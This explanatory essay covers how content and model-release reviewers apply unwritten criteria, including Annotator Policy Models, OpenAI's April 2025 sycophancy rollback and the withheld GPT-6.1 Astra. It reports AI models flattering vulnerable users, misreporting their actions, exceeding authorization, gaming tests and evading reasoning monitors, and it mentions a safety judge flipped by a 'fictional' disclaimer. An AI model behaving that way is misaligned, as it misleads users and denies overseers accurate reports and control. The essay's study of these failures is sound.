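Oesterling and colleagues ran a similar test on AI judges that label texts as safe or unsafe. They took texts that a judge had called unsafe, had GPT-4o edit out the features that seemed responsible, and asked the judge to label the edited texts. Some edits were sensible, such as replacing a dangerous object with a harmless one. But in one case GPT-4o kept the instructions for making a petrol bomb and added a note calling them fictional. The judge, also GPT-4o, changed its verdict to safe. The text was still harmful, but the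 edit exposed an unwritten criterion that an approver would want to know about.

Paired cases can only test a feature that somebody already suspects of influencing reviewers. They also take effort to make, so a company can't test every feature that might matter.

### Looking for patterns in past decisions

Regression on case features uses decisions that reviewers have already made. An analyst records each case's features, such as violence, nudity and distortion, then estimates how much each one affects the chance of a flag while holding the others constant.

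Holding other features constant matters because features occur together. Suppose a reviewer flags 30% of distorted images and only 15% of sharp ones. The reviewer may be biased against distortion, or the image generator may distort bodies most often in fight scenes, which the reviewer is supposed to flag. Comparing images with similar amounts of violence would help separate the two explanations. It can't correct for unrecorded features, so a paired-case test is still better evidence of cause.

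The same method can use facts about reviewers instead of facts about cases. Hettiachchi and colleagues had 109 people label tweets addressed to women in public life and complete questionnaires about themselves. Their politics, personality, moral outlook and sexist attitudes were related to how often they found hate speech and how well they agreed with experts. This gives a company reason to worry about who does the labelling, but it doesn't show which posts those people read differently or why, so it's little help to someone trying to rewrite the rule.

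### How an Annotator Policy Model works

Oesterling and colleagues, most of whom work at Apple, generalized the use of regression on case features. Their Annotator Policy Model is a short set of rules or weights that imitates one reviewer's labels and needs no extra work from the reviewer. Building one takes four steps.

1. List the concepts that might matter. For one dataset, GPT-4o picked out safety-related words and phrases from the texts. After merging similar ones, the researchers had 483 concepts, such as "weaponry" and "drug acquisition".
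2. Mark which concepts are present in each text. These marks should be factual. A text either mentions a weapon or doesn't, and the reviewer's labels will show whether that reviewer minds.
3. Fit a simple model that predicts one reviewer's labels from the marks.
4. Fit the same kind of model to the reference labels, which experts have settled, and compare the two. Anything that appears only in the reviewer's model may be an unwritten criterion.

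There are two options for the third step. One is non-negative logistic regression, which gives each concept a weight of zero or more. The chance that the reviewer labels a text unsafe is

1 / (1 + e^−(*b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …))

where each *x* is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it isn't, each *w* is that concept's weight, and *b* is a starting value. The starting value is usually negative, so the model predicts "safe" until enough worrying concepts accumulate.

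The other option is a set of rules, each of which requires one concept or several together. A text counts as unsafe if it satisfies any of the rules. The algorithm searches for a set that matches the labels well, with a penalty for extra rules and conditions so that people can still read the result.

### A worked example with two reviewers

Suppose a company's rule is that a chatbot's reply is unsafe if it gives usable instructions for causing harm. Two reviewers, Carla and Dev, label six conversations.

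| Conversation | User states a harmful aim | Reply gives instructions | Reply changes the subject | Reference | Carla | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Safe | Unsafe | Safe |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 5 | No | No | Yes | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| 6 | No | No | No | Safe | Safe | Safe |

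The shortest rules that fit these labels are:

- Reference: the reply gives instructions.
- Carla: the reply gives instructions, or the user states a harmful aim.
- Dev: the reply gives instructions, or the user states a harmful aim and the reply changes the subject.

Carla is judging the user, while Dev thinks a chatbot should respond to a harmful aim instead of avoiding it. Both call conversation 4 unsafe, so a supervisor who looked only at that conversation would think they had made the same mistake.

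Logistic regression could describe Dev's decisions with a starting value of −3 and weights of 5 for instructions, 2 for a harmful aim and 2 for changing the subject. A harmful aim or a change of subject alone then gives a 27% chance of "unsafe", and the two together give 73%. These weights make the right predictions, but they are easier to misread than the rules, because a reader could conclude that Dev slightly dislikes every change of subject.

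The method can depend on a single case. Without conversation 3 in the example, Carla and Dev would have identical labels, and no algorithm could tell them apart. Conversations 3 and 4 differ only in whether the reply changes the subject, so they work as a paired case. If a company's past cases don't include such pairs, someone has to write them.

### What the method found in real ratings

Oesterling and colleagues used this method on the 123 people's ratings of 350 chatbot conversations from DICES, a public dataset. This time they used 54 concepts and included descriptions of what the user and the chatbot were doing, such as "model: changing the subject". They fitted one set of rules to each person's labels and another to the expert labels, then looked for rules that appeared only in the person's set.

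This is how they found the raters who, like Carla, judged the user, and those who, like Dev, objected when the chatbot changed the subject. Another group objected when the chatbot asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic, presumably because it invited the user to continue. The experts had labelled these replies safe, but the policy didn't clearly cover follow-up questions.

The researchers also fitted rules to the majority labels of different groups of raters. When one user claimed that the Earth was flat and surrounded by a wall of ice, the chatbot responded kindly and changed the subject to Mount Everest. Millennials considered this reply unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another conversation, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. Raters with a college education labelled the suggestion unsafe, perhaps because it resembled medical advice, while those with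 a high-school education or less labelled it safe.

### How far to trust it

The researchers first tested the method on two artificial reviewers whose unwritten criteria they already knew. They had GPT-4o label texts in the role of "Alice", who treats weapons as safe, and in the role of "Bob", who treats drugs as safe. The method correctly found that the concepts unique to Alice's model were about drugs and those unique to Bob's were about weapons. This result is encouraging, but real reviewers rarely differ so sharply.

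The next test was whether the models could predict labels on new texts. Published accuracy ranged from 71% to 91%, but the 90% and 91% figures are for labels that came with one of the datasets, not for any individual reviewer. Accuracy in predicting the five AI judges' labels was between 71% and 83%. The accuracy given in the paper's summary for AI labels is more than 80%, but only five of the 20 AI-judge results in its tables are above that.

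High accuracy can also hide many missed unsafe texts. If a reviewer calls only a quarter of texts unsafe, a model that always predicts "safe" will be right 75% of the time. The sets of rules missed between 22% and 53% of the texts that AI judges had labelled unsafe, so a supervisor who reads one of these sets sees only part of what the judge objects to.

The paper gives no accuracy figures for the 123 human raters, which is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use the method on staff. The 54 concepts can form 24,804 combinations of three, and some of these will match a person's labels on 350 conversations by chance. The rule that separated Millennials from older raters had three concepts, and the rule about the cough had four. The penalty on long rules reduces the risk of a chance match, but the only real protection is to test each rule on new conversations.

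The tests with edited texts also used AI judges, so it is unknown whether human reviewers would respond to such edits in the same way. The judges and their models agreed on most of the edited texts, which suggests that the models included some real causes. The same model, GPT-4o, helped write the list of concepts, made the edits and was one of the judges.

Some of the fitted rules are odd. Under one, GPT-4o calls a text unsafe whenever it mentions vaccination. More likely, the few texts about vaccination in that dataset contained false claims, and "vaccination" was the closest concept on the list. The method can't find a criterion that isn't on the list, so a company that didn't think to include image quality would attribute its effect on reviewers' decisions to something else.

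The method also handles exceptions poorly because it assumes that a concept can make a text more unsafe but never safer. This assumption makes the models easier to read, but reviewers often have unwritten exceptions, such as allowing a slur in a history lesson. The model can represent such an exception only indirectly, for example if the list contains separate concepts for using a slur and for teaching about one.

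| Method | What it does well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for reasons | Finds criteria nobody expected | People may not know or give their real reasons |
| Paired cases | Shows whether a feature changes the verdict | Tests only features that someone suspects |
| Regression on case features | Uses past decisions and estimates the size of an effect | Confuses features that occur together |
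| Annotator Policy Models | Compare many reviewers in a form people can read | Depend on the list of concepts and can fit by luck |

These methods work best together. A company could interview a few reviewers, add what they mention to the list of concepts, and fit a model to everyone's past labels. It could then write paired cases for the two or three criteria that seem to affect the most decisions. The paired cases matter most if the company plans to retrain someone or discard their labels, because a pattern in old data is weak grounds for either.

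### Misunderstanding, ambiguity and values

After finding an unwritten criterion, a company needs to know whether it comes from a misunderstanding, an ambiguous rule or different values. The method that Oesterling and colleagues used shows what people disagree about but not why. For example, when individual raters object to a chatbot that changes the subject, the researchers call it ambiguity, but when Millennials object more than older raters do, they call it a difference of values. They acknowledge that the boundary between ambiguity and different values is often blurry.

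When a case is disputed, it can help if the supervisor first asks the reviewer what the rule requires, and then what they would decide if there were no rule.

| Cause | What the rule requires | What the reviewer would choose | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding | The reviewer gets it wrong, though the text is clear | May agree with the rule | Correct the reviewer, put the instruction on the screen and redo the affected labels |
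| Ambiguous rule | Reviewers disagree, and each can point to words that support them | May vary | Have the person in charge of the rule choose a reading and write it down |
| Different values | Reviewers agree | Reviewers disagree | Apply the rule, record the objection and take it to the people who set policy |

Carla would probably say the rule covers the whole conversation. Once her supervisor shows her the sentence about the chatbot's reply, she can stop judging the user without changing her mind about anything important. If many reviewers make the same mistake, the company should suspect its instructions or the screen layout before blaming the reviewers.

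The two psychiatrists could both defend their scores from the printed scale, which suggests that the scale is ambiguous. The company could split "boundaries" into one question about whether the chatbot says it is an AI and another about whether it recommends professional help. If A and C then gave the same answers to both, they could still disagree about whether every reply needs a disclaimer. That disagreement would be about values, and they could discuss it much more easily once they agreed on what each reply contained.

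Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would help when experts have different philosophies, and worry that it would produce conformity instead of independent judgement. They recommend asking experts to state their approach before they start and keeping their ratings separate. They also suggest sending the most disputed kinds of reply to a person or having the system act more cautiously. This makes sense for research and for finding dangerous cases, but a company that enforces a rule must eventually give one verdict on each message, even if it keeps three sets of ratings.

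Values can also differ between groups. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) analysed the same image ratings as Wang and colleagues. They simulated panels of five raters from one ethnic group and compared them with panels drawn from everybody else. Of 450 images chosen to test for bias, South Asian, Latinx and Black panels each flagged 24 to 28 (about 5 or 6%) that the other panels passed. The researchers had deliberately filled this set with disputed cases. Raters trained in a safety policy also missed many of the bias problems that the more varied raters reported.

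Reviewers can disagree because some lack information, as well as because their values differ. A reviewer who doesn't know a particular stereotype may pass an image that they would flag if someone explained the stereotype. Rastogi and colleagues had no demographic information about the trained raters, so they couldn't tell whether the raters differed because of the policy or because of their backgrounds.

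Oesterling and colleagues propose protecting minority views by adding each group's unique rules to the majority's, so that the system flags anything a group considers harmful. This could catch stereotypes that a majority vote would miss. But the rules can only add flags, so a group could get content removed but never get it allowed. Speakers of African American English, whose ordinary posts some raters wrongly call toxic, would gain nothing and might have more posts removed. How to weigh missed stereotypes against wrongly removed posts is a policy decision.

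### When the rule is incomplete

An unwritten criterion may be a sensible way to handle a case that the written rule doesn't cover. One image in the study by Wang and colleagues came from a prompt about red paint over a sleeping man. Raters marked it as violent 28 times and as not harmful four times, and several commented that the paint looked like blood. Those who flagged it may have judged what a viewer would see, while those who passed it may have relied on the description in the prompt. Both approaches are reasonable, so the company should say which one raters should use.

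Heavy use of a catch-all category can also be a sign of unwritten criteria. The labels used by Hettiachchi and colleagues included "other hate speech", for tweets that a reviewer considered hate speech but that fitted none of the four specific categories. The experts put 20 of the 50 tweets they labelled as hate speech into this category. If two-fifths of the violations fit no written definition, even the experts are relying heavily on criteria that nobody has explained. The company should read those 20 tweets and see what they have in common.

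If several reviewers independently use the same criterion, that is another reason to look at the rule, but it isn't proof, because they may share a prejudice. A better test is whether the criterion serves the rule's purpose. An objection to follow-up questions clearly does, because a question can draw a user further into a dangerous subject. A dislike of a dialect does not, even if many reviewers share it. Whether distorted faces matter depends on the rule. They are irrelevant to whether an image promotes violence, but relevant if the company wants to avoid distressing viewers.

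A company can also write the criterion as a new clause and ask whether it would be willing to publish that clause. People could debate and improve a clause such as "Flag replies that avoid the subject when a user talks about hurting someone." "Require less evidence when the writer uses African American English" is indefensible, and any reviewers' decisions that follow it need correcting.

If the company adopts a new clause, some of its reference labels will become wrong. In DICES, the experts labelled changes of subject as safe, so a company that sided with Dev would have to relabel those conversations and test its filter again. It should also recheck the cases where it told reviewers like Dev they were wrong.

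## How unwritten criteria have affected release decisions

Unwritten criteria are harder to study in release reviewers than in content reviewers, because a company can show a content reviewer two copies of an image that differ in one feature but can't easily show a release committee the same model twice. The evidence about release reviewers comes from a few decisions that somebody later explained or leaked. The best documented is the decision to release a ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew within days.

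### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

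The company's own post-mortem, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the evidence that was available before the launch.

| Evidence | Role in the review | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability, personality and usefulness | Stood in for usefulness to real users | Generally good |
| Safety tests, mostly for harm by malicious users | Could block a launch | OpenAI mentions no failure |
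| Conversations between the model and in-house experts | Informal "vibe checks" | Some testers said the model "felt" slightly off |
| A trial with a small number of users (an A/B test) | Showed which version users preferred | Users seemed to like it |

None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, and some were researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but that research wasn't yet part of the launch process. The expert testers didn't name sycophancy either, and some were more worried about a change in the model's tone and style. It is unclear from the post-mortem whether anyone had asked them to look for sycophancy.

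A few experts had a bad feeling about an OpenAI update that had good test results, and OpenAI had to decide whether to withhold it for that reason. It launched the update, citing positive signals from users.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI described the launch as "the wrong call".

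### A missing criterion and an unstated ranking

OpenAI had a written rule against sycophancy in its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, but nobody had made it a condition for release. An expert who is asked "Does the model agree with people when it shouldn't?" will probably test it with a few bad ideas and report examples. Without that question, the expert may report only that something feels off, which is much easier to overrule.

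The second fault was in how OpenAI weighed its evidence. When the testers' judgments conflicted with the numbers, OpenAI followed the numbers, although it has published no earlier instruction to do so. Adding a test for sycophancy supplies the missing criterion but doesn't change this ranking. If another model has a fault that no test measures, the only warning may again come from people who can't quantify it.

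OpenAI had some reason to rank the user trial above testers' impressions, since users outnumber testers and a company that cancelled a launch whenever one tester had a bad impression would release very little. But the trial was a poor check for sycophancy. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The trial also counted these ratings, so OpenAI trained the model partly to earn approval and then took approval as evidence that the training had gone well. A filter tested on labels with the same bias as its training labels has the same problem.

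Such a trial can add little, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one update in ten is badly sycophantic, and testers feel uneasy about 60% of those and 20% of the good ones. The user trial comes out well for 90% of the sycophantic updates and 80% of the good ones, because people enjoy flattery.

- Before any evidence, the chance that an update is sycophantic is 10%.
- If the user trial goes well, the chance is 11%.
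- If the testers are uneasy, the chance is 25%.
- If both happen, and the two signals are independent, the chance is 27%.

In this example, the users' approval very slightly raises the probability that the model has the fault. Approval from thousands more users wouldn't help, because the trial would have gone well whether or not the model had the fault. Evidence is more useful the more differently it would have turned out if the model had the fault, so a vague remark from an expert can be more useful than a precise percentage. With a 27% chance of the fault, releasing at once makes sense only if a bad release is less than about 2.7 times as bad as holding back a good one. Spending another week finding out what the testers had noticed would have been a much smaller sacrifice than cancelling the update.

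### The rule that OpenAI adopted

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination (making things up), deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch. Until then, it had used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress. It also committed to blocking launches based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests look good. Someone now has to explicitly approve the model's behaviour for each launch, weighing both quantitative and qualitative evidence. OpenAI also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.

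This rule addresses both the ranking and the missing criterion, which many post-mortems don't do. But it only allows a qualitative signal to block a launch, without specifying when one must. A committee could hear that three of ten testers dislike a model, consider this carefully, and launch anyway without breaking the rule. A more useful rule would specify what an uneasy tester can trigger, such as a two-day pause in which other testers try to reproduce the problem.

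It is also hard to check whether the rule has changed anything. Georgetown Law pointed out in July 2025 that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and hadn't arranged for anyone to verify them. In the system card for GPT-5, OpenAI claimed significant advances in minimizing sycophancy, but that claim is about the model, not the decision rule. The rule is tested only when the numbers look good but the testers are unhappy, and OpenAI hasn't published another case like that.

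### Testing against a launch date

GPT-4o's original launch in May 2024 had already led to a dispute about what decides a release. Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began* relays a Washington Post report in which unnamed sources said OpenAI's leaders pressed the safety team to complete a new testing protocol in under a week to meet a fixed date. "They planned the launch after-party before knowing if it was safe to launch," one source said.

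OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, agreed that the launch had been stressful for the safety team but denied that the company had cut corners. A member of the team that tests for severe risks also said that the company had met its obligations, but admitted that the schedule was tight and said OpenAI was "rethinking our whole way of doing it".

The same complaint resurfaced a year later. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, which relays a Financial Times report from April 2025, says testers had days to examine new models, sometimes less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. One current tester called this reckless. OpenAI responded that safety was still a priority and pointed to automated tools and tests on near-final versions of its models.

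The reports and the denials can both be true. If the written criterion is that the team must complete certain tests, a team that completes them in five days has met it. The sources seem to have had another criterion in mind, that testers should have enough time to investigate anything strange. Automation saves time on tests that somebody has already designed, but it saves much less on working out what to test for, which is the part that failed in April 2025.

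A launch date can influence a release decision without anyone weighing it against safety, because it limits how much evidence the committee has when it decides. The committee may apply its standard honestly to that evidence. But if its instructions treat missing evidence as no evidence of a problem, having less time to gather evidence makes approval easier. If the instructions set a default in advance of refusing approval when evidence is missing, the launch would be delayed instead.

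These reports are weaker evidence than the post-mortem. The sources are anonymous, they may have been unhappy with the company for other reasons, and neither report identifies a danger that longer testing would have found in a particular model. It would help to know how often OpenAI has moved a launch date because of a test result. If it has never done so over dozens of launches, the company is probably treating the date as a criterion. It has cancelled at least one planned release, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of test results.

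### The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but decided against it in late September. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn't be trusted* reported that, compared with its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, the model wrote better, handled complex jobs by itself and was less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished.

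The reasons for the reported cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra's release came mostly from an interview that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave to the Wall Street Journal. The Journal, as quoted by thezvi, reported that the model had become less honest about which actions it had taken and more inclined to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. OpenAI would look for the root cause and then train the model further with rewards for the correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

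This looks like the opposite of the April 2025 decision. The new model was more capable and might well have pleased its users, but OpenAI stopped it because of evidence about its behaviour. That fits the promise to treat deception as a reason to block a launch. By then OpenAI had also made such tests more formal. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra mentions a "blocking alignment evaluation process" that a model goes through before staff may use it.

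But GPT-6.1 Astra did badly on tests that OpenAI already had. The decision shows that poor results on behavioural tests can now stop a launch, but leaves open whether an expert's unease could stop one when the results are good.

The written criterion was the "bar" that Jain mentioned, and OpenAI hasn't published where that bar is. Comparing the decision with two others makes this harder to work out.

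| Model | Reported change from its predecessor | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | Went beyond the user's intent more often | Released |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Less honest about its actions, and exceeded its authorization more often | Withheld |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Similar on most alignment tests, but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work | Released |

Getting worse in some respect doesn't rule out a model's release. OpenAI disclosed in GPT-5.6's system card that misbehaviour had become more frequent, but reasoned that "the absolute number remains low", as quoted in Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. In about 0.25% of real coding tasks from OpenAI employees, or one in 400, the model did something that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI also reported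 that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading the monitoring of its reasoning in some tests.

Perhaps GPT-6.1 Astra got worse by a larger amount. If OpenAI's limit is an absolute rate of misbehaviour, GPT-5.6 may have been under it and GPT-6.1 Astra over it. OpenAI may also have become stricter between the two, since its agents had broken into other organisations' systems that summer and politicians were paying attention. It described GPT-6.1 Astra as a separate case from the incident that had just led it to pause training, but after a summer of reading incident reports, a committee might well need less evidence to refuse a release. That would be a change in the decision threshold, and possibly a wise one. If OpenAI published the rate of unauthorized actions for all three models on the same test, outsiders could begin to tell which explanation is right.

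OpenAI also gave up fairly little by refusing. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and OpenAI could keep the underlying model and train it again. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported a gap of nearly two months before the next Astra release. Sam Altman called the decision "normal course" on television, saying the model wouldn't have been good for users. He may be right, and it would be good if such refusals became normal. But this one is little evidence of what the company would do if refusing meant a year's delay.

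### An aircraft that everyone knew was safe

The other cases concern which evidence prevailed, but reviewers can also be so sure of the answer that the evidence hardly matters. The clearest example comes from military aviation.

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a large patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, probably because fuel had reached a very hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

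BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, had prepared a safety case for the Ministry of Defence in the years before the accident. The written criterion sensibly required the company to identify the aircraft's serious hazards and show that each was acceptably unlikely or under control. Haddon-Cave concluded that competent work would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the accident.

Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for about 30 years. People who believed this saw the safety case as paperwork to document what they already knew. BAE Systems left a large share of the hazards open or unclassified, and Haddon-Cave found that it deliberately didn't tell its customer how many. The ministry's project team accepted the work, and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported it without properly checking it.

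The unwritten criterion here was roughly "approve it unless something looks unusual", and three organisations used it. An extra signature added no protection, because the person signing relied on the same 30 years of flying. Those years were evidence only about dangers that would have become apparent by then. The chance of fire depended on a particular combination of fuel, heat and later modifications to the aircraft, and luck could have prevented a fire for a long time despite that danger.

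After the inquiry, the government created the Military Aviation Authority, an independent regulator for military flying. Haddon-Cave also wanted shorter documents that people would read, and proposed calling them "risk cases" so that writers would stop setting out to prove safety.

No AI model has been in service for 30 years, as some aircraft have. A release committee is more likely to assume that a model is safe because the last five were. OpenAI seems to have made a small version of this mistake in April 2025. It didn't announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the update to be fairly subtle. One lesson it drew was that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

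### Whom reviewers answer to, and for what

Capable people made most of these decisions, and many of them knew they might have to explain themselves later. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a research review by the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, found that whether expecting to explain a decision makes people more careful depends on the kind of accountability.

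People who know their audience's view tend to move towards it, which saves them from thinking the question through. If they don't know the audience's view, and learn before forming an opinion that they will have to justify it, they are more likely to consider objections and criticize their own reasoning. People who have already committed themselves put their effort into defending their decision.

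What people are held accountable for also affects their decisions. In an experiment by Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw, which Lerner and Tetlock discuss, participants decided how to spend a company's money after an earlier investment had gone badly. Those who expected to be judged on the results put more into the failing choice than those who expected to be judged on how they had made the decision. People judged on their method can admit that a result was bad without admitting that they did bad work, so they have less reason to hope that the first decision was right all along.

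A release reviewer often has the unhelpful kinds of accountability. Reviewers know whom they answer to and what those people want. At OpenAI, the leaders who want a product to launch also appoint the members of the Safety Advisory Group. If a launch date is already public, the company has committed itself before the review starts. And if everyone will judge the release by how users respond, a reviewer has good reason to trust the user trial over a colleague who can't explain what bothers him.

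Reviewers who had to answer for their process would be told something like, "In six months, someone who doesn't care whether we launched will ask how you dealt with each warning." They couldn't satisfy that person by guessing the preferred verdict. OpenAI's promise to approve behaviour explicitly, weighing both kinds of evidence, partly creates this accountability, provided someone outside the launch team reads the explanation.

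Accountability for process has its own problems. It can turn into the box-ticking that Haddon-Cave described if the audience checks only that every box is ticked. Lerner and Tetlock also report that accountable people sometimes give more weight to irrelevant details to show that they have considered everything. In a later experiment by Welton Chang, Tetlock and colleagues (2017), more than a thousand people forecast world events for ten months. Those who answered for their accuracy made better forecasts than those who answered for their method, though the second group was better at sharing what it knew.

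The forecasters answered many questions and could learn from their scores, but release reviewers get much less of this feedback. This is a reason to judge reviewers mainly on their process, while still scoring them. It is an inference, because none of these experiments involved people approving AI models.

### Warnings that look stronger afterwards

Published cases like these are mostly failures, because companies write post-mortems when launches go wrong and journalists don't report that some testers felt uneasy about an update that turned out fine. Suppose a company makes 40 updates and its testers are uneasy about ten of them. Four updates go badly wrong, including two of those ten. People who read only about the four failures will conclude that the company ignored its experts half the time. They won't see the eight false alarms. Cancelling every launch that made testers uneasy would have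 stopped ten updates to prevent two failures. That might be worthwhile, but nobody can judge it from the failures alone. OpenAI hasn't said how often its testers felt uneasy about earlier versions of GPT-4o.

Hindsight makes this worse. In experiments that Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people read about an obscure nineteenth-century war and judged how likely each possible ending had been. Those who knew the ending rated it more likely, even when asked to answer as if they didn't know it. "It felt slightly off" reads like a clear warning now, but in April 2025 it may have sounded like a complaint about style, which is what some testers meant by it.

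These accounts come from organizations with their own interests. OpenAI's post-mortem is unusually frank, but the company chose what to put in it, and trusting users too much makes OpenAI look better than hurrying to beat a competitor would. Georgetown Law's brief links the failure to shorter testing and to departures from OpenAI's safety teams over the previous year. This is plausible, but the brief offers no evidence that either affected this decision.

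### A record that would allow a fair test

Finding out which criteria reviewers actually use, and whether those criteria are any good, would require recording the same information about every decision before anyone knows the outcome. OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases on training runs already include recorded dissents and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, according to thezvi.

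| Written before the decision | What it would show later | Public information on the April 2025 update |
|---|---|---|
| Each tester's concern, and how likely they think a rollback is | Whether unease predicts trouble | Some testers were uneasy, but not how many |
| Each test result and the score needed to pass | Whether the bar moved | Results were "generally good" |
| Which evidence prevails if two kinds conflict | Whether reviewers follow their own ranking | User signals prevailed |
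| The planned date, and when the company set it | Whether hurried reviews miss more | The dates of the rollout |
| Who decided, and who disagreed | Whether dissenters tend to be right | No names |

The record has to cover uneventful launches and refusals as well as disasters. Someone who hasn't seen the warnings should judge how each release turned out, because a person who knows that a tester objected will look harder for problems. OpenAI made about five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, and at that rate it would take eight years to collect 40 cases. Companies could collect cases faster by including minor updates or pooling their records.

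Refused models are the hardest to assess because nobody sees what they would have done. OpenAI used a technique for GPT-5.6 that could help, called "deployment simulation", in which researchers take real conversations that users had with the previous model and have the new model respond instead. A company could run the same simulation on every model it refuses or approves, and have reviewers count the serious faults without knowing which models were refused. If the refused models turned out no worse than the approved ones, the committee would have to examine what it had based its refusals on.

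## Training reviewers before they decide

A release committee that learned only from its own decisions would need years to learn much. Training lets reviewers make some of their mistakes earlier, on cases already settled. Most of the evidence on whether training works comes from people who referee scientific papers, score grant proposals, examine medical students or rate managers.

### A training sequence

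A reasonable course for content reviewers has seven steps.

1. **Read the rule**, including its exceptions and its borderline examples.
2. **Pass a comprehension check.** This tests what the rule requires, with questions such as "Are you judging the user's message or the chatbot's reply?"
3. **Judge reference cases alone.** These are cases with answers that the company settled in advance. The reviewer records a verdict and the clause behind it.
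4. **Compare with the settled answers**, each of which comes with a reason.
5. **Discuss the differences**, starting with the cases that divided the group most.
6. **Repeat with new cases**, so that nobody can succeed by remembering the old ones.
7. **Qualify** on a further set of unseen cases before making decisions that count.

The comprehension check takes little effort and catches reviewers who misunderstand a rule, as the hypothetical Carla did when she judged the user instead of the reply. Without the check, she would get several cases wrong, and her trainer would have to work out why.

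Reviewers should judge alone before they discuss a case, because otherwise the quieter ones may copy whoever speaks first. *When less is more* describes a course for university staff who were about to rate teams of health students. A week beforehand, they scored a video of actors performing at different levels. They then met for an hour, and the trainers focused on the items where the scores differed most.

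In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, Ariel and Laban (2026) followed a similar sequence to rate whether AI answers offered comfort in place of the practical help a user asked for. Raters first scored ten shared answers, then worked independently in batches of no more than 20, and discussed any disagreement of two or more points on a four-point scale. They also learned to imagine each answer without its purely supportive sentences and ask whether a complete reply remained. Two outside raters who hadn't helped write the scale later scored 191 answers, and their agreement with Ariel and Laban on this question was 0.82, where 1 is perfect. People can evidently learn to apply someone else's scale, but the study had no untrained group, so the training may not explain the agreement.

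The qualifying test needs enough cases to distinguish accurate reviewers from less accurate ones. Suppose reviewers must get 17 of 20 cases right. A reviewer who is normally right 90% of the time has about an 87% chance of passing, but one who is normally right 80% of the time still has about a 41% chance. With 60 cases and the same 85% pass mark, those chances are about 93% and 21%. The company should also set separate limits for missed violations and false alarms, because a reviewer who flags everything will easily pass a test made up almost entirely of violations.

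### Frame-of-reference training

The middle of this sequence comes from frame-of-reference training, which psychologists proposed in 1981 for people who rate employees. Earlier courses warned raters about common errors, such as giving everyone a middling score, but the results were inconsistent. Frame-of-reference training teaches raters what performance at each point on the scale looks like.

In a typical session, the trainer reads out the definition of each quality and describes behaviour that would earn a high, middling or low score. The group watches a recorded performance, and each person rates it. The trainer writes the ratings on a whiteboard, leads a discussion, and explains why the performance deserves a particular score. The session can take 45 minutes.

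To teach the "boundaries" scale, on which the three psychiatrists disagreed, a trainer would show reviewers one chatbot reply that deserves a 2, one that deserves a 3 and one that deserves a 4. Preparing those examples would reveal the scale's ambiguity before anyone used it.

*Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) combined more than four times as many studies as a 1994 review and confirmed that the method makes ratings more accurate. The average gain was about half a standard deviation, which would put a typical trained rater ahead of about 69% of untrained ones. That is smaller than the gain of about 0.8 standard deviations in the 1994 review, but still respectable for such a short course.

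The kinds of accuracy that training improved most included raters' ability to tell better performers from worse ones on a given quality and their memory of what the performers did. In these studies, a rating is "accurate" if it matches the scores agreed by experts. If a company's experts have judged a reference case wrongly, good training will teach their mistake to every reviewer.

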